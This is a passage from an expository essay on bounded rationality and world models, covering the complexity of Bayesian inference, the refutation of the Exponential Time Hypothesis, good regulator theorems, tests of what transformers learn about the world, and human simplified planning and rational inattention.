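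A Bayesian network shortens the list of probabilities an agent needs, but calculating with them is still NP-hard. Gregory Cooper proved this in 1990 by turning a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle is to decide whether a set of true-or-false variables can meet a list of conditions, each on up to three variables, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The network has a fair coin for each variable, a node for each condition, and further nodes that check whether all the conditions hold. The probability that they all hold is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast way to calculate probabilities in any Bayesian network would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and with it every problem in NP.

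In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed that approximate answers are hard too. Suppose an agent could always estimate, with an error below 0.5, how likely the first variable is to be true given that all the conditions hold. An estimate of 0.5 or more would mean the actual probability is above zero, so some solution makes the variable true. A lower estimate would mean some solution makes it false. The agent could set the variable to that value and repeat the process with the next one until it found a complete solution, if there is one.

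Planning is harder still when the agent sees only part of the world's state, because the best action may depend on everything it has observed so far. If the number of steps is limited, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. If the number of steps is unlimited, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can always determine whether a good enough plan exists. An agent that gives less and less weight to later rewards can still get close to the best plan, because it can ignore everything after a certain point.

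Games raise a similar problem. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, but finding one is PPAD-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in the class PPAD. Problems in this class always have a solution, but every known general method may take exponentially many steps to find one.

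### Small decisions can be hard too

These problems become hard as the number of variables, steps or strategies grows. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, 2026) shows that even a decision as small as the cook's can be intractable.

In Liu's model, the states, acts, utilities and initial probabilities are fixed, and there can be very few of them, so only the evidence varies. The agent receives a signal and has the program that produced it from the true state and some random numbers. The agent isn't told how likely each signal is in each state, which the cook did know for floating eggs. An investor is in this position if they understand how a company's records, its managers' choices and its auditors produce the published accounts. The agent has to use the program and the signal to choose an act in polynomial time.

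Liu proved that one method can do this for every program and every signal if and only if a single act is best in every state, in which case the agent can ignore the signal. The proof assumes that P ≠ PP, which is weaker than assuming P ≠ NP.

The cook can illustrate the proof. With the utilities used earlier, the bowl and the saucer are equally good when the egg has a 0.875 chance of being good. Take any logical formula, and let z be the share of all possible assignments that make it true. Following Liu's construction, it is possible to write a program with only two possible signals, one of which leaves the cook with this probability that the egg is good:

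(1 − z) × 0.85 + z × 0.90.

This is above 0.875 exactly when z is above 1/2. So a cook who always chose correctly between the bowl and the saucer could tell, for any formula, whether most assignments make it true. Answering that question is a standard hard problem, and a formula with 60 variables has more than a quintillion assignments.

An approximate choice might seem easier. Using the saucer gives the cook 9 out of a possible 10 if the egg is good and 7 out of a possible 8 if it is rotten, so it always achieves at least 87.5% of the best utility. No other act has a better worst case. Liu proved that, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee more than this after every signal. (Liu's utilities have to be positive, so the lost omelette counts as very slightly above 0.)

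In this proof, each state has its own formula, and the signal appears only if a random assignment satisfies the formula for the true state. If the method then picks the bowl, the signal can't have proved that the egg is rotten. So "rotten" can't be the only state whose formula has a solution, and dropping its formula doesn't change whether any formula in the set has one. Repeating this step many times would solve every problem in NP.

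The cook could also aim to do well on average rather than after every signal. A cook who ignores all evidence and always uses the bowl has an expected utility of 9.50, which is 96% of the 9.90 expected from always knowing the state of the egg. Liu shows that no polynomial-time method can guarantee more across all programs, even if it uses random numbers and may fail some of the time. This result needs a stronger assumption, BPP ≠ SZK, which several cryptographic systems also depend on. The percentages in both approximate results depend on where the utility scale's zero is set, so these results are less informative than the one about exact choice.

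The result about averages does not apply to programs with a limited number of possible signals. The cook can run such a program many times for good eggs and for rotten ones, count how often each signal appears, and act on the counts. With two possible signals, Liu's formula gives about 118,000 runs for each kind of egg as enough to achieve 99% of the best average utility with 95% confidence. With a thousand possible signals, it gives about 22 million. The stricter standards could not be met even with two signals, but the signals that cause difficulty under those standards can involve choices too close to matter much, or can be too rare to affect the average.

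### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

None of these results depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a more specific assumption that turned out to be false in October 2026. Trying every assignment in a 3-SAT puzzle with n variables takes 2ⁿ steps. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a method from 1985 that takes about 1.618ⁿ. For 60 variables, this reduces more than a quintillion steps to about 3.5 trillion, but the growth is still exponential. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that exponential growth is unavoidable, meaning that for some constant ε above zero, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT puzzle in 2^(εn) steps.

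OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that refutes the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). According to Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm on October 16 with no human input. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the running time as 2 to the power of a constant times n × log log n / √(log n), where n is the number of variables. This exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n. If the constant were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the exponent would still equal n at 65,536 variables and would fall to half of n only at about 10⁷⁷ variables.

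Claims that relied on the hypothesis to show that a problem takes strictly exponential time have lost their support. In 2010, for example, Johan Kwisthout, Hans Bodlaender and Linda van der Gaag used it to argue that fast inference in Bayesian networks is possible only when the network's structure is close to a tree. Related conjectures were refuted within the same few weeks, according to *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026). Proving such limits for general computers without unproved assumptions is far beyond current techniques.

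NP-hardness is unaffected because it never depended on the hypothesis. The new algorithms take much longer than polynomial time, so whether P equals NP is still open.

Many of the lost bounds also survive in a slightly weaker form. Brunner and colleagues go back to a 1990 conjecture by Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt, which the new algorithms don't contradict. The Exponential Time Hypothesis ruled out every algorithm with an exponent growing more slowly than n for problems such as colouring a network with three colours. The older conjecture still rules out exponents such as n^0.99. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, recovers other bounds from a different assumption, about how hard it is to find a group of k people in a crowd who all know one another. Paturi seems to have been right when he told AFP that research built around the hypothesis would not simply disappear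 (The Standard, *Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026).

### Are these only worst cases?

If P ≠ NP, no method can solve an NP-hard problem both quickly and correctly on every input. The inputs that agents actually meet may still be easy. Programs for satisfiability problems routinely handle industrial formulas with very many variables. Liu also says that his results don't make every signal hard to interpret, and the floating egg was an easy one.

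The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues have replied to this objection in detail. In *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (2008), van Rooij argued that a theory of what the mind computes has to describe something a mind could compute in a realistic time. A theorist who answers that the hard inputs never come up should say what the ordinary inputs have in common and show that the problem is tractable for those.

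A problem that is hard in general can often become manageable when some feature of it stays small. If a salad may contain at most four of the thirty ingredients, there are only 31,930 possible salads, and the diner can consider them all in about nine hours instead of 34 years. Similarly, inference is fast in a Bayesian network shaped like a tree.

Van Rooij and her colleagues think such restrictions are needed even for approximation, because approximate Bayesian inference is also intractable in general. Quick rules for reaching the Bayesian answer have a similar limit. If P ≠ NP, any rule that is fast on every input must give the wrong answer to an NP-hard problem on some inputs. Such a rule may still work well on the inputs people meet, but that depends on the environment and needs evidence.

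This reply seems right, but it weakens the conclusion. Hardness results show that an agent can be both fast and accurate only where its problems have some helpful structure, not that agents usually choose badly. Where the world lacks that structure, the agent can build it into the model, for example by treating ingredients as if they never affected one another's taste. It may then leave out facts it knows and has room to store, because including them would make the model too slow to use.

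## Whether capable agents need a model, and what AI systems' models contain

If an agent can do better by leaving facts out of its model, it might do best with no model at all. A thermostat seems to work without one. It turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm, without predicting how the temperature will change.

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that far more capable agents could work on the same principle. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) summarises him as arguing that the world is its own best model and that all intelligent behaviour can come from a loop of sensing and acting. An agent that can look at the world whenever it needs to has less reason to store a model of it.

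Accurate models of real systems are hard to learn, and an agent that plans with a poor model will plan badly. Many AI systems instead learn to go straight from observations to actions, and some handle a wide range of tasks. But these systems may learn a model even if nobody builds one in, so their success doesn't show that an agent can do without one.

### The good regulator theorem

The best-known argument on the other side is Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). A regulator is anything that keeps outcomes steady despite disturbances. Conant and Ashby concluded that anyone designing a regulator has to model the system, and that a brain, as an efficient regulator for its owner's survival, has to learn by forming models of its environment.

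Conant and Ashby's theorem proves less than that. Suppose the temperature outside is 10, 20 or 30 degrees, and a building's controller can warm the rooms by 10 degrees, cool them by 10 degrees or do nothing. The controller can keep the rooms at the same temperature every day only by heating on cold days, doing nothing on mild days and cooling on hot days. The weather then determines the controller's action, which is all that Conant and Ashby required of a model.

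If the building has a gas heater and an electric heater that have the same effect, a controller that tosses a coin between them on cold days works just as well, but the weather no longer determines its action. Conant and Ashby proved that a best possible regulator never needs such coin tosses. If two actions in the same situation led to different outcomes, the regulator could make its outcomes less varied by changing how often it took each one, so it wouldn't have been the best possible. In a best possible regulator, both actions therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop one of them without changing its outcomes.

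Conant and Ashby's theorem covers only the simplest of the best regulators. They acknowledged that other equally good regulators might not be models, but called those unnecessarily complex.

Even the simplest regulator may contain very little information about what it regulates, since Richens and colleagues point out that a regulator that takes the same action in every situation also counts as a model. If thick walls kept the rooms at 20 degrees in all weather, a controller that never did anything would count as a model of the weather. So would one that kept the rooms at a constant 45 degrees, because success in the theorem depends only on how little the outcomes vary.

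Conant and Ashby also argued for anticipation, using a cow as their example. A centre in the cow's brain makes its muscles and liver produce more heat, but only after its blood has cooled. A thermostat has the same limitation. When icy air blows on the cow, however, its skin senses the cold first, and its blood warms up without cooling first. An agent that responds to the causes of errors can prevent errors that a thermostat can only correct. But this requires only a well-placed sensor and a suitable reflex, which Brooks could accept.

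### A model that an observer supplies

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved a version of the theorem that applies to every good regulator, using a different definition of a model. They say an agent has a model if an observer can consistently treat the agent's internal states as beliefs about its environment.

For example, suppose a thermostat has to keep a room between 19 and 25 degrees. The room warms by one degree a minute when the heating is on and cools at the same rate when it is off. The thermostat switches the heating off when it reads 24 and on when it reads 20. Once it is running normally, the room is always between 20 and 23 degrees when the thermostat is in its "on" state, and between 21 and 24 when it is in its "off" state.

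An observer can treat these ranges as the thermostat's beliefs, because they change as a sensible person's beliefs would. Someone who thought the room was between 20 and 23 degrees, with the heating on, would expect it to be between 21 and 24 a minute later. If the thermostat then reads 24, it switches to "off", which stands for the belief that the room is between 21 and 24. That belief is less precise than the reading, but it is true. Virgo and colleagues let an agent forget details in this way, as long as it never rules out a possibility that its evidence leaves open.

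The general proof works the same way. If an agent can keep things within acceptable limits, there is a set of acceptable pairs of agent and environment states that the system never leaves once it is inside. For each agent state, the observer collects the environment states paired with it in this set. These are the states the agent "believes" possible, and because the system never leaves the set, the beliefs stay true over time.

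But the model may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state and therefore one unchanging belief. A detective who rules out suspects one by one is at the other extreme, and the thermostat, with two beliefs, is in between. Because a model can be as trivial as the doorstop's, Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's advice that a designer should always start by building one.

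Brooks could accept this theorem too. The thermostat has a model in the observer's sense, but it doesn't use one to predict what would happen if it left the heating off.

### What an agent with many goals must know

A thermostat has only one goal. Richens and colleagues asked what an agent must know to achieve many goals, including ones that take many steps.

Their agent lives in a world with a finite number of states, can always see which state it is in, and can get from any state to any other. It has at least two actions, and each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. They define a model as a set of estimates of these transition probabilities.

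A goal can have several parts that the agent must complete in order, and it can offer alternatives. A maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth is the number of parts in its longest sequence. Richens and colleagues mainly assume that, for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1, the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as a perfect agent would. They assume nothing about how the agent learned or works inside.

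They proved that an observer can work out the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices. Suppose a stiff door opens 70% of the time when a robot pushes it, and the observer doesn't know this figure. The method has four steps:

1. Give the robot a goal with two alternatives. In both, it has to push the door ten times, coming back to it after each push. One alternative succeeds if the door opens at most r times, and the other if it opens more than r times.
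2. Make the alternatives start with different moves, so that the robot's first move shows which one it is pursuing.
3. Start with r = 0 and repeat with higher values. The robot first chooses "more than r", and at some point switches to "at most r".
4. Work out the probability from the switching point. The chance of more than six openings is 65% and the chance of more than seven is 38%, so a perfect robot switches at r = 7. It would switch there only if the door's chance of opening were between about 0.65 and 0.74.

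With 100 pushes, a perfect robot would switch at r = 70, which narrows the range to between about 0.694 and 0.704. Repeating the method for every transition produces a complete model without anyone looking inside the robot.

An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. If P is the true probability, the error in the observer's estimate is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For the door, where P is 0.7, this formula gives the following limits:

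| Goal depth n | Largest error if δ = 0.1 | If δ = 0.5 | If δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The deeper the goals an agent can handle, the more accurate its model must be. An agent that succeeds 10% as often as a perfect one on goals of depth 1,000 must know about as much about the door as an agent that succeeds 90% as often on goals of depth 100. The agent can still be ignorant of rare events. If the door opened only 1% of the time, the limit on the model's error at depth 100 with δ = 0.1 would be 0.015. That is larger than the 0.01 probability itself, so the agent might not know that the door can open at all.

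The argument fails for an agent whose goals concern only the next state. Suppose such an agent wants to get through a door now, and one door opens 70% of the time and another 40%. It only needs to know that the first is better, and it would make the same choice if the figures were 99% and 1%. Richens and colleagues proved that an observer can't use the choices of even a perfect agent of this kind to put limits on any transition probability.

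They also tested the method on agents that broke the main assumption. In a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions, they trained agents on random experience, and every agent failed completely at some goals. The models recovered from these agents were still accurate on average, and the error shrank as goal depth increased, at about the rate the theorem gives.

The theorem shows that an agent's choices contain the information in a model, but not that the agent uses this information to plan. The goals in the proof are also close to direct questions about probabilities, so it is not surprising that an agent that does well at them reveals those probabilities. An agent could be good at ordinary jobs without being good at these goals. Richens and colleagues think that many other sets of tasks would also reveal a model, but they leave finding them to later work. It is also unclear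 how much an agent must know about facts it cannot observe.

So Brooks's position holds for agents with a single goal or only immediate goals, but fails for an agent that can reliably achieve a wide range of long-term goals, at least in a world it can fully observe.

### Knowing the world in pieces

No realistic agent is reliable at every long-term goal. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this in *World Models in Pieces* for agents that choose their actions from the current state and their goal. If such an agent is even slightly worse than perfect, then for any fixed share of the best possible success rate, some sufficiently deep goal will bring the agent's rate below that share. Small failures compound, so an agent that is 99% as likely as a perfect one to complete each part of a goal is only 37% as likely to complete 100 parts in a row, and less than 1% as likely to complete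 500.

Lu and colleagues therefore certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends only on the transition being tested. As with the door, the agent has to bet on how often something will happen, and its bets give a range for the probability. If the true probability lies in that range, the transition passes, and the agent's choices imply an estimate guaranteed to be close to the truth.

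This guarantee can be much tighter than the earlier one. In one comparison at depth 100, it guaranteed an error of at most 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 for the formula of Richens and colleagues.

The tester has to know the true probability, or have a good estimate from a simulator or past records. The tester can therefore use the method to check what an agent knows about a familiar world, but not to learn about an unfamiliar one from the agent. Lu and colleagues also proved that where an agent performs badly, one can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour looks good. An observer who assumed the agent was competent could mistake this model for the real world.

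Lu and colleagues tried the method on an agent that had learned a maze of 625 locations from random walks and knew some parts much better than others. When they put a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, the agent collected the key and unlocked the door by a nearly optimal route. When they put a pen and some paper at transitions that had failed, it behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops. They had built this agent to plan with an explicit model, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on a large AI system. An agent may also know a transition and still plan badly, so a failed test doesn't prove ignorance.

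### A street map from taxi rides

These theorems are about agents that do well at many goals. Most AI systems learn from a narrower task, such as predicting the next item in a sequence, and they can do that task very well with a poor model of the world.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, on directions for taxi trips in Manhattan. The networks' only task was to predict the next turn. One network learned from 2.9 million shortest routes. Nearly all the turns it predicted were legal, and 97% of its routes between new pairs of places were the shortest possible. Vafa and colleagues could also identify the taxi's current intersection from the network's internal activity 91% of the time.

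Legal moves are weak evidence that a program has a good model of a game. Suppose two players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 spaces high, until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

Vafa and colleagues therefore looked at longer sequences. Two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination should allow the same onward directions. The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 on a test of whether it treated such routes alike, where a perfect map would score 1. They also reconstructed the street map implied by the routes of another network, trained on random walks through the city. The map contained streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

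These faults mattered when there were detours. Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced the turn a network had chosen with another legal turn, picked at random. When they replaced 1% of turns, the share of valid routes from the network trained on shortest routes fell from 99% to 69%, and at 10% it fell to 8%. The network trained on random walks still produced valid routes 97% of the time when they replaced half its turns. Its training data contained far more unusual routes, which gave it a more useful map, though not a coherent one.

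### Orbits without a law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with planets. They asked whether a network that could predict orbits had also learned Newton's law of gravity. Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would go from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained those orbits with his law, which also applies to other problems.

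Researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect. They then trained it further on examples of the gravitational force on planets, and looked for a formula that fitted its predictions of that force. Under the correct law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The network's predictions fitted a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force depended on only one of the masses and not on distance.

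This test is harder than it may seem because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the network had little information about one of the quantities in Newton's law. A comparison system that recovered the law had direct access to the masses. But the missing masses don't explain why the formula leaves out distance, since the network could work out distances from the positions.

The taxi and orbit networks had between 89 million and 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and each was trained on a single kind of data. They are far smaller and more specialised than today's leading AI systems, so their failures are weak evidence about what those systems have learned.

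### Evidence from larger systems

The 2024 study also tested general language models with puzzles about where three people are sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues left only one possible arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, its answers about which further clues were possible often differed between the two sets, and it scored 0.21 out of 1. GPT-4 is now well behind the best models.

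Later results are more favourable. *From Word to World* (2026) reports that language models with enough training learned coherent rules for five text-based environments, and improved predictably as data and model size increased. Checking actions against such a model's predictions improved GPT-4o's results in a simulated online shop by 5.5%. The benefits depended on how complex the environment was and how much of the possible behaviour the training covered. The effect of coverage fits the finding that the taxi network trained on random walks performed better.

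Physical facts are often not enough to predict what people will do. If someone moves a woman's mug to a cabinet while she is looking away, she will look for it where she left it. In *Mental World Modeling*, Fei and Zhao (2026) tested eight AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 448 scenes in text, pictures or video. The models had to choose one person's most likely next action from six options.

In the full version of their procedure, the AI model first describes the physical scene and what each person believes, wants and feels. It then works out what the person in question can see and know, simulates the result of each option, and rates the results. Fei and Zhao also tried simpler methods and versions with parts removed. The scores below are F1 scores, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100, averaged over the eight models.

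| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| See the six options but not the scene | 31.3 |
| Answer directly | 63.3 |
| Reason before answering | 74.6 |
| Reason six times and take the most common answer | 77.9 |
| Full procedure | 87.9 |
| Full procedure without mental states | 75.8 |
| Full procedure without physical states | 71.4 |
| Human participants | 98.5 |

The same AI models did much better when they had to write out a model of the scene, which suggests they can infer more about people than they use when answering directly. Leaving mental states out of the written model removed about half of the gain. The full procedure helped GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest-scoring model, most on scenes that depended on relations between people, raising its score from 66.5 to 92.9. The largest remaining source of error was predicting how an action would change the situation.

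Fei and Zhao built the test scenes around the same categories of mental state that their procedure uses, which may have favoured the procedure. It also marks down socially inappropriate actions, although people sometimes take them.

Video generators have a similar weakness. *MindWorldBench* (2026) compared eleven systems that turn a picture into a video. The videos generally looked good and made everyday sense, but the systems were much worse at making characters act on their intentions and at keeping the facts of a scene consistent.

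### How a model can be good enough and still wrong

Further tests by Vafa and colleagues on the board game Othello suggest how a network can predict so well with a faulty model. They took a network that had learned to predict moves and trained it further to reconstruct the board. It often got the board wrong, but the board it produced frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one.

Two different board positions can allow the same legal moves. A network trained only to predict legal moves can treat them as the same position without making any mistakes, so more of the same training may never teach it to tell them apart.

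The merged boards cause errors only when a new task depends on the difference between them. Vafa and colleagues gave several kinds of network new tasks, such as saying which player had more pieces on the board. Networks that were better at telling different boards apart generally learned these tasks better. A network that only ever has to pick a legal move can sensibly ignore which player is ahead.

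## How an agent should choose what to leave out

What an agent can safely leave out depends on the decisions it faces. Someone who wants to win at Othello, for example, has to keep track of who is ahead. A fact is worth keeping if it improves the agent's choices enough to justify the effort of keeping it in mind. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) similarly recommends that an AI system's model be accurate about whatever matters for the system's choices, without having to reproduce everything else.

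### Planning with only some of the causes

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, turned this idea into an exact rule. They treat a task as a collection of cause-effect relations. In a living room, for example, pulling the coffee table moves it, and walking into the couch stops you. A construal is a subset of these relations, and the agent plans as if no others existed. Someone whose construal includes the table but not the couch might plan to drag the table backwards and trip over the couch.

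The agent makes its plan in the simplified task but has to carry it out in the real one. The value of representation of a construal c is therefore

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c),

where π_c is the best plan according to the construal, U(π_c) is the expected utility of following that plan in the real task, and C(c) is the number of relations in the construal. This is a form of resource rationality, with the cost of thinking measured by how much the agent has to keep in mind.

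Suppose a short route to a goal takes 10 steps, but obstacle X is on it, and bumping into X adds 6. A clear route takes 13 steps. Obstacle Y is on neither route. The agent loses one point for each step it takes and one for each obstacle it keeps in mind.

| Obstacles kept | Planned route | Steps it really takes | Cost of keeping | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Short | 16 | 0 | −16 |
| X | Clear | 13 | 1 | −14 |
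| Y | Short | 16 | 1 | −17 |
| X and Y | Clear | 13 | 2 | −15 |

The agent should keep X and forget Y. If bumping into X added only 2 steps, the agent should forget both, because the short route would take 12 steps and still be the best choice. Knowing about X would add a penalty of 1 without changing the decision. If bumping into X added 3.5 steps, knowing about it would change the decision but save only half a step, which is less than the penalty. In this example, X is worth keeping only if bumping into it adds more than 4 steps.

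A good construal can therefore make false predictions. When X adds 2 steps, an agent that leaves X out expects to arrive after 10 steps but takes 12. Even so, no other construal would serve it better.

### What people remember of a maze

To find out whether people simplify like this, Ho and colleagues asked online participants to steer a dot through mazes on a grid. Each maze had the same cross of walls in the middle and seven obstacles whose positions changed from maze to maze. Seven obstacles allow 2⁷ = 128 construals. The researchers calculated the value of each construal, then used these values to calculate the probability that a nearly ideal planner would keep each obstacle.

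In the first study, 161 participants each solved twelve mazes. After each maze, they rated on an eight-point scale how aware they had been of each obstacle. They reported more awareness of the obstacles that the ideal planner would keep. The same was true in a second study, in which the obstacles disappeared after the first move, so that participants had to plan the whole route in advance.

To test whether people just notice whatever is close to their route, the researchers designed four "critical" mazes with obstacles that mattered for the decision but were far from the best route. X is such an obstacle, since an agent that knows about it takes the other route. After these mazes, 78 participants saw a green obstacle and a yellow one and had to say which one had been in the maze and how confident they were. The ideal planner's construals predicted both their accuracy and confidence.

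Two control studies tested whether people would remember the same obstacles without planning. In one, new participants looked at the same patterns for as long as the original participants had, while waiting for a red dot to appear. In the other, they followed a trail of crumbs along an original participant's route. Accounting for the controls' answers reduced the estimated effect of the construal on recall accuracy by only about a tenth. It reduced the effects on confidence and reported awareness by more than 60%, so much of those two effects may come from seeing the maze or moving through it.

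Ho and colleagues also compared their prediction with ten alternatives, including two methods of searching through possible routes and several measures of distance. They removed one predictor at a time from a combined statistical model and measured how much the fit worsened, using a score that penalises extra predictors. In the first study, removing an obstacle's distance from the participant's route worsened the score by 1,080 points, compared with 499 for the construal prediction. For recall accuracy in the critical mazes, where the researchers had separated distance from relevance, removing the construal prediction worsened the score by 112 points, and removing any alternative worsened it by at most 6. Distance therefore explains a lot in ordinary mazes, where the relevant obstacles tend to be nearby, but very little in the critical mazes.

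Two further experiments tracked planning more directly by showing participants each obstacle only while they held the mouse over it. The construal predictions helped explain which obstacles participants looked at and for how long.

### How people find a good simplification

These experiments are strong evidence that people drop irrelevant obstacles when they plan. Ho and colleagues also concluded that people balance simplicity and usefulness optimally, but they acknowledged that they had not explained how people find good construals. Their own program had to make a plan for each of the 128 construals and test it in the full maze, which was much more work than planning once with all seven obstacles.

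Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, call this a paradox. An agent that simplifies to save effort can't first work out exactly what every simplification is worth. The regress objection raised the same problem about choosing a method of deciding. They propose that people build the construal while they plan:

1. Start with the goal and the fixed walls, and imagine a route.
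2. Follow the route in imagination, checking each next step against the visible maze.
3. If an obstacle is in the way, add it to the construal and plan again.
4. Gradually forget obstacles that have not come up for a while.

An agent that used this procedure in the earlier example would imagine the short route, run into X, add it and switch to the clear route. It would end up with the best construal without considering Y. But it would also add X unnecessarily if bumping into it took only 2 extra steps, because the procedure adds an obstacle before finding out whether it matters.

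Chen and colleagues reanalysed the maze data and found that their procedure predicted which obstacles people used the mouse to look at better than the ideal planner did. The correlations in the two experiments were 0.88 and 0.95 for the procedure, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for the planner. The procedure and the planner predicted recall in the critical mazes almost equally well, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.93.

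They then designed a task in which the two accounts disagreed. Participants predicted which of five sections of the floor a ball would land in after falling past a set of obstacles. The ball would hit some obstacles without changing where it landed. Others strongly affected where it landed, but the ball would hit them only about half the time. An ideal planner would ignore the obstacles that made no difference, but people remembered them well, and better than the ones that mattered. The step-by-step procedure's predictions had a correlation of 0.84 with people's recall, and the ideal planner's had a correlation of −0.65. People seem to remember what they come across while imagining the outcome, which is usually, but not always, what matters.

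Attention also limits which obstacles people can leave out. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* (2025), da Silva Castanheira, Shea and Fleming reanalysed Ho's data and ran a new experiment. They found that people who were aware of one obstacle tended to be aware of its nearest neighbours too, relevant or not. Awareness was closer to the ideal when the relevant obstacles were mostly on one side of the maze. The number of obstacles is therefore only a rough measure of mental effort. Two relevant obstacles next to each other may be easier to keep in mind than two far apart, and an irrelevant one between them may be hard to ignore.

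These findings count against the value of representation as a description of how people simplify, but not as a standard for judging their simplifications.

### Paying for information by the bit

A construal either includes an obstacle or leaves it out, but an agent can often also choose how precisely to know something. For example, a commuter might study a bus timetable, glance at it or ignore it.

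The economist Christopher Sims built a theory called rational inattention around the choice of what to leave out. *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) assumes that what people observe can affect what they do only through a channel with limited capacity, like a telephone line that can carry only so much data. Later versions let people take in as much information as they like, but each unit lowers their payoff by a fixed amount.

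The unit comes from information theory. If a fact has several possible values with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

Entropy measures uncertainty. A fact that is equally likely to be true or false has an entropy of 1 bit, and one the agent is sure about has an entropy of 0. The agent gives up payoff in proportion to how much it expects its observations to reduce its uncertainty. This is roughly like giving up a fixed amount for each well-chosen yes-or-no question. The rate is λ, which *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) describes as the payoff a person gives up for each unit of information.

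Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, worked out how an agent that buys information optimally would choose. If option i would really pay vᵢ, the probability that the agent picks it is

P(i) = qᵢe^(vᵢ/λ) / (q₁e^(v₁/λ) + q₂e^(v₂/λ) + …),

where qᵢ is the probability of picking option i before the agent has looked at anything. These starting probabilities depend on the agent's prior beliefs and on λ. The formula uses natural logarithms, so one bit costs about 0.69λ.

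Matějka and McKay illustrate the theory with buses and a train. In a simplified version, the train is worth 0.5 and the bus is equally likely to be fast, worth 1, or slow, worth 0. If λ is 0.25, finding out for certain whether the bus is fast costs 0.17. The commuter's options compare as follows:

| How much the commuter checks | Average payoff | Cost of information | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
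| The best amount | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| Until certain | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.58 |

With the best amount of checking, the commuter takes the bus 88% of the time when it is fast and 12% of the time when it is slow. A commuter who sometimes takes a slow bus may therefore be using attention as well as possible.

The best kind of checking depends on the alternatives. If the train were worth 0.7, the commuter would take a fast bus only 61% of the time and a slow one 3% of the time. If the train were worth more than about 0.83, the commuter would always take it without checking the bus timetable.

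Ignoring evidence because of a prior belief can be harmful when the belief is wrong. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) describes an employer deciding whether to hire an applicant. If the employer already thinks that people from the applicant's group are unlikely to be good enough, it may not be worth reading the application. An employer who is mistaken about the group will then reject good applicants without seeing the evidence that would correct the mistake.

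The theory handles duplicate options well. Suppose the commuter takes the train half the time and a red bus half the time, and then a blue bus is added that the commuter knows is just as fast as the red one. A common formula for choice, the one above with equal starting probabilities, treats the buses as separate options, so it predicts that the train's share will fall to a third. Rational inattention predicts that the train will keep its half, because the commuter gains nothing by telling the buses apart.

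Entropy is not always a realistic measure of effort. Maćkowiak and colleagues discuss experiments in which people judge which of two colours of ball is more common. This is much harder when the split is 49 to 51 than when it is 10 to 90, but if either colour is equally likely to be the more common one, the answer carries one bit of information in both cases. Entropy is a more realistic measure when someone can simply ask which colour is more common.

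The theory has the same gap as Ho's. An agent has to know a lot about a problem to work out which information is worth attending to. Maćkowiak and colleagues reply that people behave as if they had done this calculation, mainly in decisions they make often. A recruiter who reads hundreds of applications, for example, learns where to look. They don't expect the theory to work as well for a driver when the car in front bursts a tyre and spins out of control.

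### Merging states that make no difference

An agent can also simplify by treating several states of the world as one, which researchers call state abstraction. A cook can treat brown and white eggs alike, because the colour of the shell affects neither the omelette nor the chance that the egg is rotten.

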